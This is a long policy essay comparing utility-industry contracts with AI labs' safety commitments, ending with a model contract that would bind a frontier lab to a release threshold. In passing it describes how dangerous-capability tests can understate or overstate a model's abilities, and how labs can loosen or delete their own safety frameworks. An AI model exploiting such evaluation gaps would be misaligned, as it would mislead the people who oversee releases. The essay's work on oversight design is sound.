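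These terms are arguably the strongest legal constraint on any American AI lab. SB 53 does not let anyone block a release, and the White House Accord is voluntary. OpenAI's committee can stop a model before it causes harm, its members may not consider shareholders' profits when deciding, and the two attorneys general can sue if the nonprofit abandons its role. But enforcement depends on the attorneys general learning what happened inside the company and being willing to sue.

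### Why other labs are out of reach

Google, Meta and SpaceX develop AI as ordinary for-profit companies. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, and a trust it designed helps choose its board. None of these companies has charitable assets to convert, so none needs an attorney general's consent to reorganize. A state that wanted a similar safety committee at one of them would have to pass a law or negotiate without this leverage.

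Even with OpenAI, the attorneys general had the most leverage before they agreed not to object. They got written commitments, unlike the Michigan township that approved General Motors' tax cut without asking for one, but they can no longer withhold consent to the restructuring. They would have another chance to object if OpenAI proposed to change the nonprofit's rights. A company planning a new lab now has a good reason not to start it as a charity, since OpenAI's founders had to negotiate with two states for about a year to change theirs.

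## Which features kept commitments enforceable

Most of the commitments described so far have some useful features and lack others, so comparing them helps show which features mattered. OpenAI's agreements with the two attorneys general have an outside enforcer and no end date, but they don't set the amount owed for a breach. AEP Ohio's tariff sets that amount to the dollar, but its collateral runs out years before the contract does.

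### Eight commitments compared

The table covers eight commitments now in place. "Part" means the feature exists but has a serious gap. "Consent to amend" means the company cannot change the terms without someone else's agreement.

| Commitment | Measurable duty | Outside enforcer | Money in advance | Cost of leaving | Consent to amend | Term fits the risk | Binds parents and successors | Public text | Adversarial review |
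|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Seoul AI safety commitments | Part | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| California's SB 53 | Part | Yes | No | No | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act and its code | Part | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | No |
| OpenAI's state agreements | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Part | Part | No |
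| DTE's Saline Township contracts | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | No |
| AEP Ohio's data center tariff | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Yes |
| Texas order on Oncor, 2018 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The text of every commitment is at least partly public, which is the easiest feature for a company to concede. Only the two electricity deals with data centers put any money at risk in advance. The Oncor order requires no collateral because its purpose is to protect a utility from its owner. The utility has a steady income, so there is no large future payment to secure.

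The evidence that these features work is uneven.

| Feature | Where it worked | Where its absence did harm | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable duty | The EU fined Microsoft €561 million over a missing browser screen | OpenAI's safety team reportedly got far less than the promised fifth of computing power | Strong |
| Outside enforcer | Courts upheld gas producers' claims against pipelines | xAI missed its Seoul deadline at no cost | Strong |
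| Money in advance | Ohio's queue fell from 30,000 to 13,000 megawatts once developers had to pay for studies | Gas producers commonly settled for 10 to 20 cents on the dollar | Moderate |
| Cost of leaving | No slump has yet tested a data center's exit fee | Two Kentucky smelters left on a year's notice | Strong for the harm, weak for the remedy |
| Consent to amend | NextEra could not remove Oncor's protections | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Strong |
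| Term that fits the risk | Oncor's independent board had no end date and outlasted its parent's bankruptcy | Kentucky customers are still paying for plants the smelters no longer use | Moderate |
| Binds parents and successors | Century Aluminum had to honor a notice given by the smelter's previous owner | No clear case yet | Weak |
| Public text | North Carolina's attorney general quoted the pledge to Duke Energy | Duke's $325 million discount stayed secret until a rival sued | Moderate |
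| Adversarial review | Ohio's commission heard two rival plans and chose the stricter one | Opponents could not test DTE's savings estimate for Saline Township | Weak |

The Kentucky smelters appear twice because their contracts had neither a long term nor an exit fee. Either would have helped, but this case cannot show which matters more.

A duty is measurable only if somebody can check it in time to act. The dispute over the word "aggregate" in DTE's Saline Township letter has since become a dispute over accounting in its Google contracts, where DTE compares costs and benefits over the whole 20-year term. According to a statement from Attorney General Dana Nessel's office in The Alpena News, the commission concedes that other customers will subsidize the data center from 2035 to 2038. Nessel objects that the whole-term comparison makes the costs hard to challenge until the contract ends.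 A strict yearly test, however, would forbid even a small shortfall that later payments would more than cover. A running balance that earned interest would avoid both problems.

Adversarial review has the weakest support of the features that regulators control. Ohio's commission held an evidentiary hearing before choosing between the rival plans. Michigan's commission held no hearing, though its chair, Dan Scripps, said the commissioners had reviewed all the redacted material themselves (Planet Detroit, 2025). The environmental group ELPC objected that a staff review of a secret file had replaced meaningful public review (*Michigan Regulators Conditionally Approve DTE's Saline Township Data Center Power Plan*). Yet the Michigan contract has a minimum billing demand similar to Ohio's and a longer term, so the hearing did not obviously produce tougher requirements. The clearer difference is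 that Nessel and the environmental groups had no standing to seek a rehearing in Michigan because there had been no hearing.

### New leaders, new owners and new markets

A new chief executive can undo any commitment the old one could have undone alone. When leaders change, the features that matter most are therefore a measurable duty, an outside enforcer and a requirement that someone else consent to changes. Collateral matters less, because the company still has the same money and debts under a new leader. There is little evidence on the risk from leadership changes. OpenAI dissolved its safety team after the team's two leaders resigned, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without changing its chief executive.

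A commitment is safer with two independent enforcers than with a single elected official, who may be replaced. Term limits require Nessel to leave office at the start of January 2027, and her successor will decide whether to continue her appeal over the Saline Township contracts. The environmental groups have appealed separately, so the case does not depend on that decision.

A change of owner shows whether an obligation stays with the company. Oncor is the best evidence, because four successive bidders had to deal with the same regulator. The Texas commission's power to refuse a sale mattered more than any successor clause. The Saline Township contracts are weaker, because Oracle could sell shares in its subsidiary to the project's investors without DTE's consent. Cash collateral or a bank's letter of credit would stay in place whoever owned the company.

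When the market falls, a company may want to get out of its commitment and may also be unable to pay, as some gas pipeline companies were in the 1980s. An enforceable contract alone cannot solve that, so money paid in advance, the cost of leaving and the length of the term matter most.

Scripps said of the Saline Township contracts that if AI turned out to be a bubble, "even in that worst case scenario, customers are still protected" (WXYZ). That is hard to accept after the gas cases, while the size of DTE's collateral stays secret. The commission's later Google deal guarantees 15 years of payments, as Allnutt reported, compared with about ten at Saline Township. Nessel pressed for stronger terms in the Google case, but Google may also have been willing to promise more.

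### Collateral as a hostage

The economist Oliver Williamson explained in a 1983 article why a customer might want to give its supplier security, and developed the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A supplier can often serve a customer more cheaply by first investing in equipment that is of little use to anyone else, but the customer can cancel once the equipment exists. Williamson uses the term "hostage" for whatever the customer would lose by canceling.

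Suppose the equipment costs $10 per unit of product, and making each unit costs another $30. A unit will be worth between $0 and $100 to the customer, with every value equally likely, and the customer learns the value only after the supplier has invested.

| | Customer can cancel for free | Customer loses a $10 hostage if it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which the supplier breaks even | $50 | $40 |
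| Customer buys if the unit is worth more than | $50 | $30 |
| Chance of a sale | 50% | 70% |
| Customer's average gain | $12.50 | $14.50 |

In the first column, the supplier makes a $20 margin on half of its orders, which just covers the equipment. In the second, it recovers the $10 equipment cost every time, from either the price or the hostage. With the hostage, the customer pays a lower price and is better off on average, even though it sometimes loses the $10.

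Ohio partly fits this model. AEP Ohio refused to connect new data centers for 28 months, until the commission approved the tariff and told the utility to lift its moratorium. Customers then signed for 5,642 megawatts. The utility had been unwilling to build for customers who held free places in a queue, but it began signing contracts once they stood to lose money. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues instead that the moratorium and the tariff both treat promising customers as liabilities and could drive them to other states. A shortage of transmission capacity also contributed to the moratorium, so the tariff's financial terms may not fully explain the signings.

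In Williamson's model, the customer volunteers the hostage in return for a lower price. That part of the model fits data centers less well, because a regulated utility charges every customer on a tariff the same rates and gives no discount for posting more collateral. The utility may also expect other customers to cover any loss. Ohio's commission therefore had to impose the terms, and the industry's trade group said it was "very disappointed" (WYSU, 2025).

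Williamson's ideal hostage equals the full cost of the specialized investment. AEP Ohio's collateral is less than that even before it starts to shrink.

A supplier that holds a customer's money as a hostage might also be tempted to provoke the customer into canceling so that it can keep the money. Williamson gives the example of a king who loves his two daughters equally and would do better to hand over the ugly one, because the captor is less likely to want to keep her. Parisi (2017) therefore distinguishes hostages, which have little value to the holder, from collateral, which is usually worth the same to both sides. AEP Ohio's settlement reduces the temptation because the utility may not simply keep the collateral it collects. Williamson suggests that a regulatory commission can also protect customers who have paid in advance.

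The holder can also overestimate what the hostage is worth to the other side. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William to guarantee the surrender of a castle. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons, and the king relented. Signatories to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge staked only their reputations, and officials may overestimate how much the companies value those reputations.

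Finally, the holder must be willing to use the hostage, which is one advantage of Ohio's ban on waiving filed charges.

### Regulators as administrators of long contracts

Collateral works best against a risk that both sides can describe in advance. In *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, Goldberg (1976) considered cases where they cannot do this. He treated utility regulation as a long-term contract between a company and all its customers, which the regulator administers on the customers' behalf. He thought many of the problems economists had blamed on regulation would arise under any arrangement for providing such a service.

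Goldberg was answering Harold Demsetz, who had proposed in 1968 that cities could auction the right to run a utility to whichever company offered the lowest price. Some historical evidence supports Goldberg. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) describes research by George Priest on American cities that had granted gas, water and streetcar franchises, typically for 20 to 30 years. The cities struggled to specify the service and adapt the terms. They tried writing more detailed contracts, and when those also failed, they wrote general ones and left the details to council committees or arbitrators. State utility commissions did much the same job on a larger scale.

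Later evidence from cable television is less favorable to Goldberg. A survey of 221 communities found that more than a fifth had experienced problems such as major disputes or delays, but most were satisfied. Communities with regulated rates were less satisfied on five of eight measures. Crocker and Masten caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because cities probably used contracts where they expected them to work.

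Ohio is the best recent example of what Goldberg described. A year after approving the tariff, the commission issued an order adding the rules on default power supply that the tariff had lacked. The commission's chair, Jenifer French, said the order built on "the commitments under the Ratepayer Protection Pledge", according to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio's *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026). An administrator can therefore turn a loose public promise into a definite duty, though Ohio's commission could have issued the same order without the pledge.

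But the value of an administrator's discretion depends on its judgment and independence. Kentucky's commission left Big Rivers' remaining customers to pay for surplus plants, and Michigan's has twice accepted contracts that the state's attorney general considers too weak. Goldberg's theory explains why somebody must be able to adjust a long-term commitment, but those adjustments may not favor the public.

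### Who can change the terms

| Commitment | Who can revise it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky smelter contracts | Either smelter could end its own contract on a year's notice | Both did |
| 1980s gas contracts | The pipeline and producer together, while federal regulators could change the rules around them | Most pairs settled for less |
| Oncor's protections | The Texas commission | It refused NextEra and set stricter debt limits for Sempra |
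| AEP Ohio's tariff | The Ohio commission | It added rules on generation |
| Saline Township contracts | DTE and Oracle's subsidiary with the commission's consent, and the commission alone for standard prices | No reported change |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Each signatory can leave | Some companies oppose stricter state rules |
| Labs' safety frameworks | The lab, though the EU's AI Office can challenge a change | All three leading labs loosened some terms |
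| OpenAI's agreements | OpenAI and the attorneys general together, though the nonprofit can give up its controlling shares after 21 days' notice | No reported change |

The promises in the labs' frameworks are weak because each lab can rewrite its own framework alone. Anthropic, for example, never had to break its commitment to pause, because it could delete the commitment instead.

The gas contracts show the danger of terms that are too rigid. If every producer had refused to renegotiate, more pipelines would probably have followed Columbia Gas into bankruptcy, and producers might have recovered even less. Spiller argues in *An Institutional Theory of Public Contracts* that private parties usually adjust informally to surprises while the relationship is worth keeping, whereas parties to public contracts may have to choose between performing and going to court. A utility and its customer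 can't informally adjust a filed tariff either, but the commission can still change it.

Federal law gives regulators less freedom over private contracts. In 1956 the US Supreme Court ruled that a gas pipeline could not raise a customer's contract price just by filing a higher rate. *The Mobile-Sierra Rule* (2000) quotes the court's finding that the Natural Gas Act "evinces no purpose to abrogate private rate contracts as such." As Hempling explains in *Mobile-Sierra Doctrine* (2013), a commission therefore cannot let parties out of their contracts unless the public interest requires it. When utilities tried to escape expensive power contracts they had signed during the western energy crisis of 2000 and 2001, the court held in 2008 that federal regulators must presume such rates to be reasonable unless they seriously harm the public. State commissions usually have more power to change retail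 rates, even for customers with existing contracts.

That power is a risk for the company too. Crocker and Masten cite Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller's comparison of telephone regulation in several countries, which found that private companies kept investing only where the law limited regulators' discretion, the rules were hard to change, and institutions enforced both restraints. A data center company that signs for twelve years in Ohio accepts that the commission may tighten the terms halfway through, so it can fairly ask for a hearing, published reasons and a right of appeal.

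The record therefore favors giving the power to revise commitments to a public body that must follow those procedures. The Texas commission comes closest to this arrangement. It kept Oncor's core protections when a strong buyer wanted them removed, but changed the details for a different buyer that made an acceptable offer.

### Limits of the comparison

Large-load tariffs are too new to show much about enforceability. AEP Ohio's took effect in July 2025, and no customer can leave by paying its exit fee before 2030. The written terms look strong, but so did those of the 1981 gas contracts, which later proved hard to enforce.

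The cases are also not a random sample, because disputes produce hearings, lawsuits and news coverage, while a promise that a company quietly keeps leaves little public record. The comparison may therefore make voluntary promises look worse than they are. Including Oncor biases the comparison the other way, because a profitable monopoly is unusually easy to protect.

A third problem is that companies may accept binding terms only when they already mean to comply. Berkshire Hathaway Energy agreed to Oncor's protections and NextEra did not. If Berkshire had planned to leave Oncor alone anyway, the protections would not have changed its conduct, but they would still have helped identify a suitable buyer. Economists call this effect screening, as distinct from bonding, where the terms change what a company does later.

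Ohio only partly avoids this problem. The technology companies proposed lighter terms and lost, so they did not choose the rules. But each developer chose whether to sign, and those that did might have stayed for twelve years even without an exit fee.

The most convincing evidence comes from companies that wanted to escape a commitment and could not do so freely. NextEra wanted full control of Oncor, and the Texas commission refused. Gas pipelines wanted to pay nothing for gas they did not take, and most had to pay something. These cases support using an outside enforcer and requiring consent for amendments. No data center company has yet tried to leave a contract backed by large collateral, so the evidence that collateral changes behavior after signing is mostly theoretical.

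## How a frontier lab could be bound to a safety commitment

AEP Ohio can read a data center's meter, apply a published price and send a bill. If the customer doesn't pay, the utility can draw on the customer's collateral, which protects other customers from the loss until it runs out. A promise about AI safety is harder to enforce this way, because experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate and no payment can undo a catastrophe.

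### What does not carry over from electricity

Most safety promises are what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. Suppose the capability is guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The most direct test would be to give novices basic equipment and the model, then check whether they succeed more often than a control group. Nobody can run that test, so developers substitute lab work with a harmless microbe or, more often, written questions.

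These substitutes can understate or overstate a model's abilities. A model may show an ability only after someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it tools. A model that scores well may be repeating answers from its training data.

The possible losses are also too large for any lab to repay. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2022 that the Covid-19 pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion in lost output through 2024. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand this fall, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock offering documents. If its model helped someone start a comparable pandemic, that money would cover about 1 percent of the economic loss. A safety term therefore has to work before a release, unlike an exit fee, which can work after a default.

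A utility has a reason to watch its customer, because it loses money if the customer fails. A lab's customers mostly want the next model sooner, and they couldn't see much if they looked. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that regulators can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but trade secrets and confidentiality agreements hide how the leading models work.

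### Why a utility commission can't put model safety in a tariff

Frontier labs need enormous amounts of electricity, but a utility commission may lack the legal authority to make service conditional on safety testing, because its powers come from a statute about utilities. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), civil rights groups wanted the federal power regulator to forbid job discrimination by the companies it supervised. The US Supreme Court held that the regulator could consider discrimination only where it affected the companies' costs. The Court said that a duty to serve the public interest was "not a broad license to promote the general public welfare."

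State commissions work under their own statutes, but a state court would probably reason the same way. AEP Ohio can disconnect a data center whose load disturbs the grid because doing so protects electric service, but a rule about pathogen tests would not. Oregon's conditions on the power that data centers use rest on laws its legislature passed.

Even if a utility commission had the authority to enforce a safety commitment, the company before it would often be a subsidiary or a landlord rather than the lab. For example, cutting off power to the Saline Township data center would punish Oracle for a decision made at OpenAI, which could run the same model in another state.

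### Eight places to put the promise

| Vehicle | Who can enforce it | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The agency or attorney general that it names | A legislature has to pass it, and technical definitions age quickly |
| Settlement with an attorney general | That attorney general, in court | The state needs leverage first, and the terms bind one lab |
| Government purchase, lease or testing agreement | The agency that signed, and sometimes whistleblowers | A new administration can drop the terms |
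| Lender covenant | The lenders | A lab with plenty of cash doesn't need the loan |
| Cloud contract | The cloud company | It profits from the lab's growth |
| Insurance policy | The insurer, by raising the price or refusing a claim | Policies cap or exclude the worst losses |
| Posted bond | Whoever the bond names | A lab will risk it if a release is worth more |
| Company charter | Shareholders, or a body that the charter empowers | Insiders may control the amendments |

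Only a statute can bind every lab without its consent. California's SB 53 does so but lets each lab decide what to promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a federal agency to set the standards, test models before release and follow a defined procedure for stopping a dangerous one. The group wants the government to do the testing at first because there is no independent market for private auditors yet. The federal government can already delay a release without such a procedure. In June 2026, the administration restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to withhold GPT-5.6 temporarily.

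Bank regulation offers a model for AI safety standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed the scenarios for their own stress tests. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 led the Federal Reserve to write the scenarios, though banks could still use their own models to estimate the losses. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, proposes dividing responsibility the same way for AI, with regulators defining the danger levels and labs doing much of the technical work.

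A settlement can be quicker than a statute, but an attorney general needs leverage to get one. OpenAI's restructuring provided that leverage in 2025, and California's November 2026 lawsuit against the company could provide it again. A settlement approved by a judge could set conditions for tests and releases. If OpenAI then broke the court's order, the state could bring a contempt case, which is much faster than a new suit for deception.

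### Federal contracts and federal land

A government that buys AI services can put a safety term in the purchase contract. If the lab broke that term, the agency could cancel the contract, though it may not want to if it relies on the model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss plus penalties, and a whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money.

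This law has already been used to enforce technical promises. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket engine maker, paid $9 million in 2022 to settle a former employee's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms in federal contracts. The former employee received $2.61 million. But the Supreme Court said in 2016 that if the government knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the breach didn't matter to it. If officials knew that a lab had skipped a safety test and kept paying, they could therefore weaken a whistleblower's case as well as the government's own.

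The United States came close to making model evaluation a condition of leasing federal land for AI data centers. On January 14, 2025, President Biden signed *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, an order telling the defense and energy departments each to find at least three federal sites for the data centers. Companies that leased the land would have had to pay the full cost of building and running the facilities. They would also have had to evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there, though the models would not have had to meet a set standard.

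President Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025. His replacement order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, also opens federal land to data centers and speeds up permits, but it does not require model evaluations. The Energy Department named its first four sites the next day. If a lab had already signed a lease with the evaluation term, Trump would have had to renegotiate the lease, but no lab had, so he could drop the requirement by signing a new order.

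Testing agreements are weaker still. Those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US government in 2024 let officials examine models but not block their release.

### Lenders, cloud companies and insurers

Private parties can make safety a condition of doing business, and some have enforced comparable terms. The Italian utility Enel sold bonds whose interest rate would rise by 0.25 percentage points if it missed a target for cutting emissions. It missed its 2023 target and paid the higher rate. The same increase on $10 billion of a frontier lab's debt would add $25 million a year in interest, a small amount for the lab. A lender could instead demand full repayment after a breach, but lenders want to be repaid with interest and commonly waive a breach for a fee.

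Cloud companies have more leverage because they can switch off a lab's computers, but they also have the most to lose. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic, also own shares in it. Since April 2026 OpenAI has been free to sell its products through any cloud provider, so one provider's refusal would no longer keep an OpenAI model off the market.

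Insurers would lose money after a disaster, which gives them an incentive to prevent one, up to the limit of the policy. Nuclear power shows how this can work. American reactor owners must carry $500 million of insurance per site and contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion if any reactor has a serious accident, so each owner has a financial interest in how the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners founded an inspection body, whose ratings affect what the industry's mutual insurer charges. A federal regulator backs up this system and can close a reactor. AI has no equivalent pool, and since January 2026 standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability coverage.

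### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can also bind itself through its charter, the document that sets out who controls it. The best-known attempt by a frontier lab is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by lawyers who designed the trust, the trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and they must use that power to serve the company's mission as well as its profits.

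Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, keeps the trust and adds a special share for the seven founders. The trust elects a majority of the board, and the founders' share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so public investors can't outvote either the trust or the founders.

The trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four is a "designated" director. If the trust nominates that person, or removes them without alleging misconduct, a board committee can refuse and send the decision to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust therefore firmly controls three seats and the founders three, and the employees can decide the last. This is why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

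*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that Anthropic's trustees have no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. If they objected to a release, they could replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release itself. Anthropic's trust already existed when the company dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, so although the trust protects the company's mission, it does not bind the company to any particular commitment.

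Outsiders can't enforce the arrangement. Under the 2023 design, only the company and large, long-standing shareholders could take the trust to court, and a supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous analysis written before the filing, loops (2026) found no such override in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. If the override still exists and counts the founders' new votes, nobody could use it without the founders. Delaware law adds little, because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit against its stated purpose.

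The share held by Anthropic's trust has no expiration date, while the founders' share lapses if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The trust would gain power as founders left. Its current members are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

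Selling shares to the public will make caution harder to sustain. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly". The same article notes that Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, where it had no legal force.

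Anthropic could close the main gap by writing a specific release rule into its charter and requiring a separate vote of the trust to change it. The founders would then need the trustees' agreement to loosen the rule, no matter how many votes the founders held.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large future profits. The idea is that companies will promise more when the cost seems remote. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world economic output, 1 percent of the portion between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent of the portion between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent of anything above that.

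With world output at about $120 trillion, a company with a yearly profit of $100 billion would owe nothing under the schedule. One with $1.2 trillion would owe about $11 billion, and one with $3.6 trillion would owe about $491 billion. Today's directors can accept the schedule at little expected cost because they think profits are unlikely to reach the top brackets.

According to the proposal's legal analysis, directors of a Delaware company could probably make this promise despite their duties to shareholders. Courts defer to directors' business judgment and have long allowed corporate gifts that plausibly help the company, for example by winning goodwill or attracting staff. A gift of $491 billion would be hard to defend in the year it fell due, but the clause is easier to defend because directors agree to it years earlier, when its expected cost is small. A safety commitment should pass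 the same test more easily, because avoiding a disaster is in the shareholders' interest too.

OpenAI's cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose, but the company and its investors removed it in 2025, as profits large enough to reach it became easier to imagine. A promise that is easy to make early needs someone outside the company who can refuse to release the company from it later. There is less time to arrange this for safety thresholds than there was for profit thresholds, because labs already treat some of their models as having dangerous capabilities.

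### The panel that would have certified AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed to let outsiders decide a disputed question about what an AI system could do. From 2019, OpenAI licensed to Microsoft only its technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies defined that point. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A private 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as systems able to generate about $100 billion of profit for early investors. The profit threshold was much easier to check, but a profitable chatbot might reach it without being generally intelligent.

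According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. On October 28, 2025, the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any such declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft would stop receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then instead of in 2030. The announcement did not name the panelists or define a test for AGI.

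The panel existed on paper for six months. In February 2026 the companies said the process for determining AGI was unchanged. On April 27 Microsoft announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", under a total cap. The announcement does not mention the panel. Willison interprets the quoted phrase as ending the clause, and The Decoder reports that the clause is gone.

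OpenAI and Microsoft could delete the panel because nobody else had a right to it. They had created it because OpenAI stood to gain if the panel confirmed its declaration, and Microsoft stood to gain if the panel rejected it. A lab and its cloud provider would both gain from releasing a risky model, so neither would have a reason to insist on a neutral judge. The panel also could not act until OpenAI made a declaration. A safety verifier with the same limit could not act unless the lab announced that its model was dangerous.

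### One sentence turned into a contract

A typical promise is "We will not release a model above this risk threshold without these safeguards." The terms below use the earlier example of a lab with a limit of 40 on a pathogen test. The other party is a state attorney general, and every number is illustrative.

| Term | Wording | Loophole it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The rule covers any model that scores 40 or more on any run of the test, and any model that the verifier has not tested | Skipping the test |
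| Safeguards | An outside team with 300 hours of access must fail to obtain any answer on a sealed list, and the model's weights must pass a security inspection | Calling weak safeguards adequate |
| Release | Any access for customers or partners, or use by staff outside the testing team | Running the model privately for months |
| Verifier | A public testing body, or a firm that it appoints, chooses the questions and runs them; the lab pays a fixed fee | Shopping for a friendly auditor |
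| Remedy | A court can halt the release without proof of harm, and the lab forfeits its bond | Arguing that nobody was hurt |
| Security | A $2 billion bank letter of credit, which the parties resize every year | Running out of money |
| Amendment | The lab can tighten the rule at any time; loosening it takes the attorney general's written consent after 60 days' public notice | Raising the limit before a launch |
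| Successors | The rule binds affiliates, and nobody can buy or license the weights without signing it | Moving the model to another company |
| Duration | No end date, with a review every two years | Waiting for the rule to expire |

The trigger needs the most care. Ayobami criticizes Meta's framework for relying on phrases such as "significant uplift", and warns that one lab could hold back a model that another lab would judge safe by its own scale. A numerical limit avoids that problem but creates others. The Carnegie primer recommends a buffer, so if the danger starts at a score of about 50, the limit should be lower. The lab may also train its models on similar questions, so the verifier has to be able to replace them without the lab's permission. The verifier should also test the model at its best, with tools and extra training, since a determined user would do the same.

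A strict limit will sometimes delay a harmless model, so the lab should be able to appeal to a small technical panel that must rule within, say, two weeks. It is harder to decide what should happen when the verifier misses its deadline. If the lab may then release the model, an understaffed verifier provides no protection. If the lab must keep waiting, a slow verifier can damage a company that has done nothing wrong. Letting a judge decide is slower than either rule but avoids both results.

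The attorney general may also be busy, or friendly to the lab, so a second enforcer would help. The contract could give the same right to another state's attorney general, or to employees on the model of the False Claims Act.

### When a bond would stop a release

The $2 billion bond deters a release if the lab expects to lose more by releasing the model than it would gain. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion by Mowshowitz's account. If a new model would raise the revenue of a lab that size by 10 percent, and half of the increase would be profit, each day of delay would cost the lab about $9 million.

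| Reason to release early | Gain | If forfeiture is certain | If forfeiture is an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguards need 60 more days | $550 million | Deterred | Deterred |
| The safeguards need 180 more days | $1.6 billion | Deterred | Not deterred |
| A rival would otherwise take 10 percent of revenue for three years | $10 billion | Not deterred | Not deterred |

If a lab has an even chance of keeping the money, the bond deters it only as much as a certain loss of $1 billion would. Making verification reliable would therefore add as much deterrence as doubling the bond. The bond fails completely in the last case, which the labs' own clauses about rivals anticipate. Deterring a breach in that case at even odds would take a bond of more than $20 billion. A lab with $131 billion could afford that, and would pay a bank $300 million a year at the 1.5 percent fee assumed for the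 Saline Township letter of credit. A young competitor probably could not, so a flat bond would favor the incumbents, and setting it as a share of revenue would be fairer.

A lab close to bankruptcy is harder to deter, whatever the size of the bond. If it is going to fail anyway, its creditors bear the loss of the bond, so its managers may risk the release.

Bonds work best when they can pay to repair the damage, as in American coal mining. Since 1977 an operator has had to post a bond before digging, large enough for the government to restore the land if the operator doesn't. The regulator can estimate the cost of moving earth and planting grass, so it can set the amount. Some states accepted the companies' own promises in place of a bond, and had more than $2 billion of them outstanding from three large producers that went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A safety bond can't be sized to the cost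 of repair, so it works only as a deterrent, and enforcement has to rely mainly on the court's power to halt a release.

That order is useless once a lab has published a model's weights. The bond is then the only remedy left, so it should be larger for an open release.

The forfeited money should go to neither the verifier nor the attorney general's own budget, or they would profit from finding a breach.

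### Courts may refuse to enforce the bond

American courts enforce a sum fixed in advance if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss from a breach, but not if it is a penalty meant to frighten the other party into performing. In *Lake River Corp. v. Carborundum Co.* (1985), a company shipped less abrasive powder than the minimum it had guaranteed to a firm that bagged it. The federal appeals court refused to enforce the agreed charge for the shortfall because the formula always gave the bagging firm more than it had lost.

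A $2 billion forfeit for a release that harmed nobody would invite the same objection. The parties could argue that the loss is very hard to estimate, which courts do consider, but the forfeit is plainly meant to frighten the lab.

The contract could avoid the rule by letting the lab choose between waiting for the safeguards and paying $2 billion to release without them. Courts upheld the gas pipelines' take-or-pay clauses on similar reasoning. But this turns a prohibition into a fee, which a lab would pay if it expected to gain $10 billion from the release.

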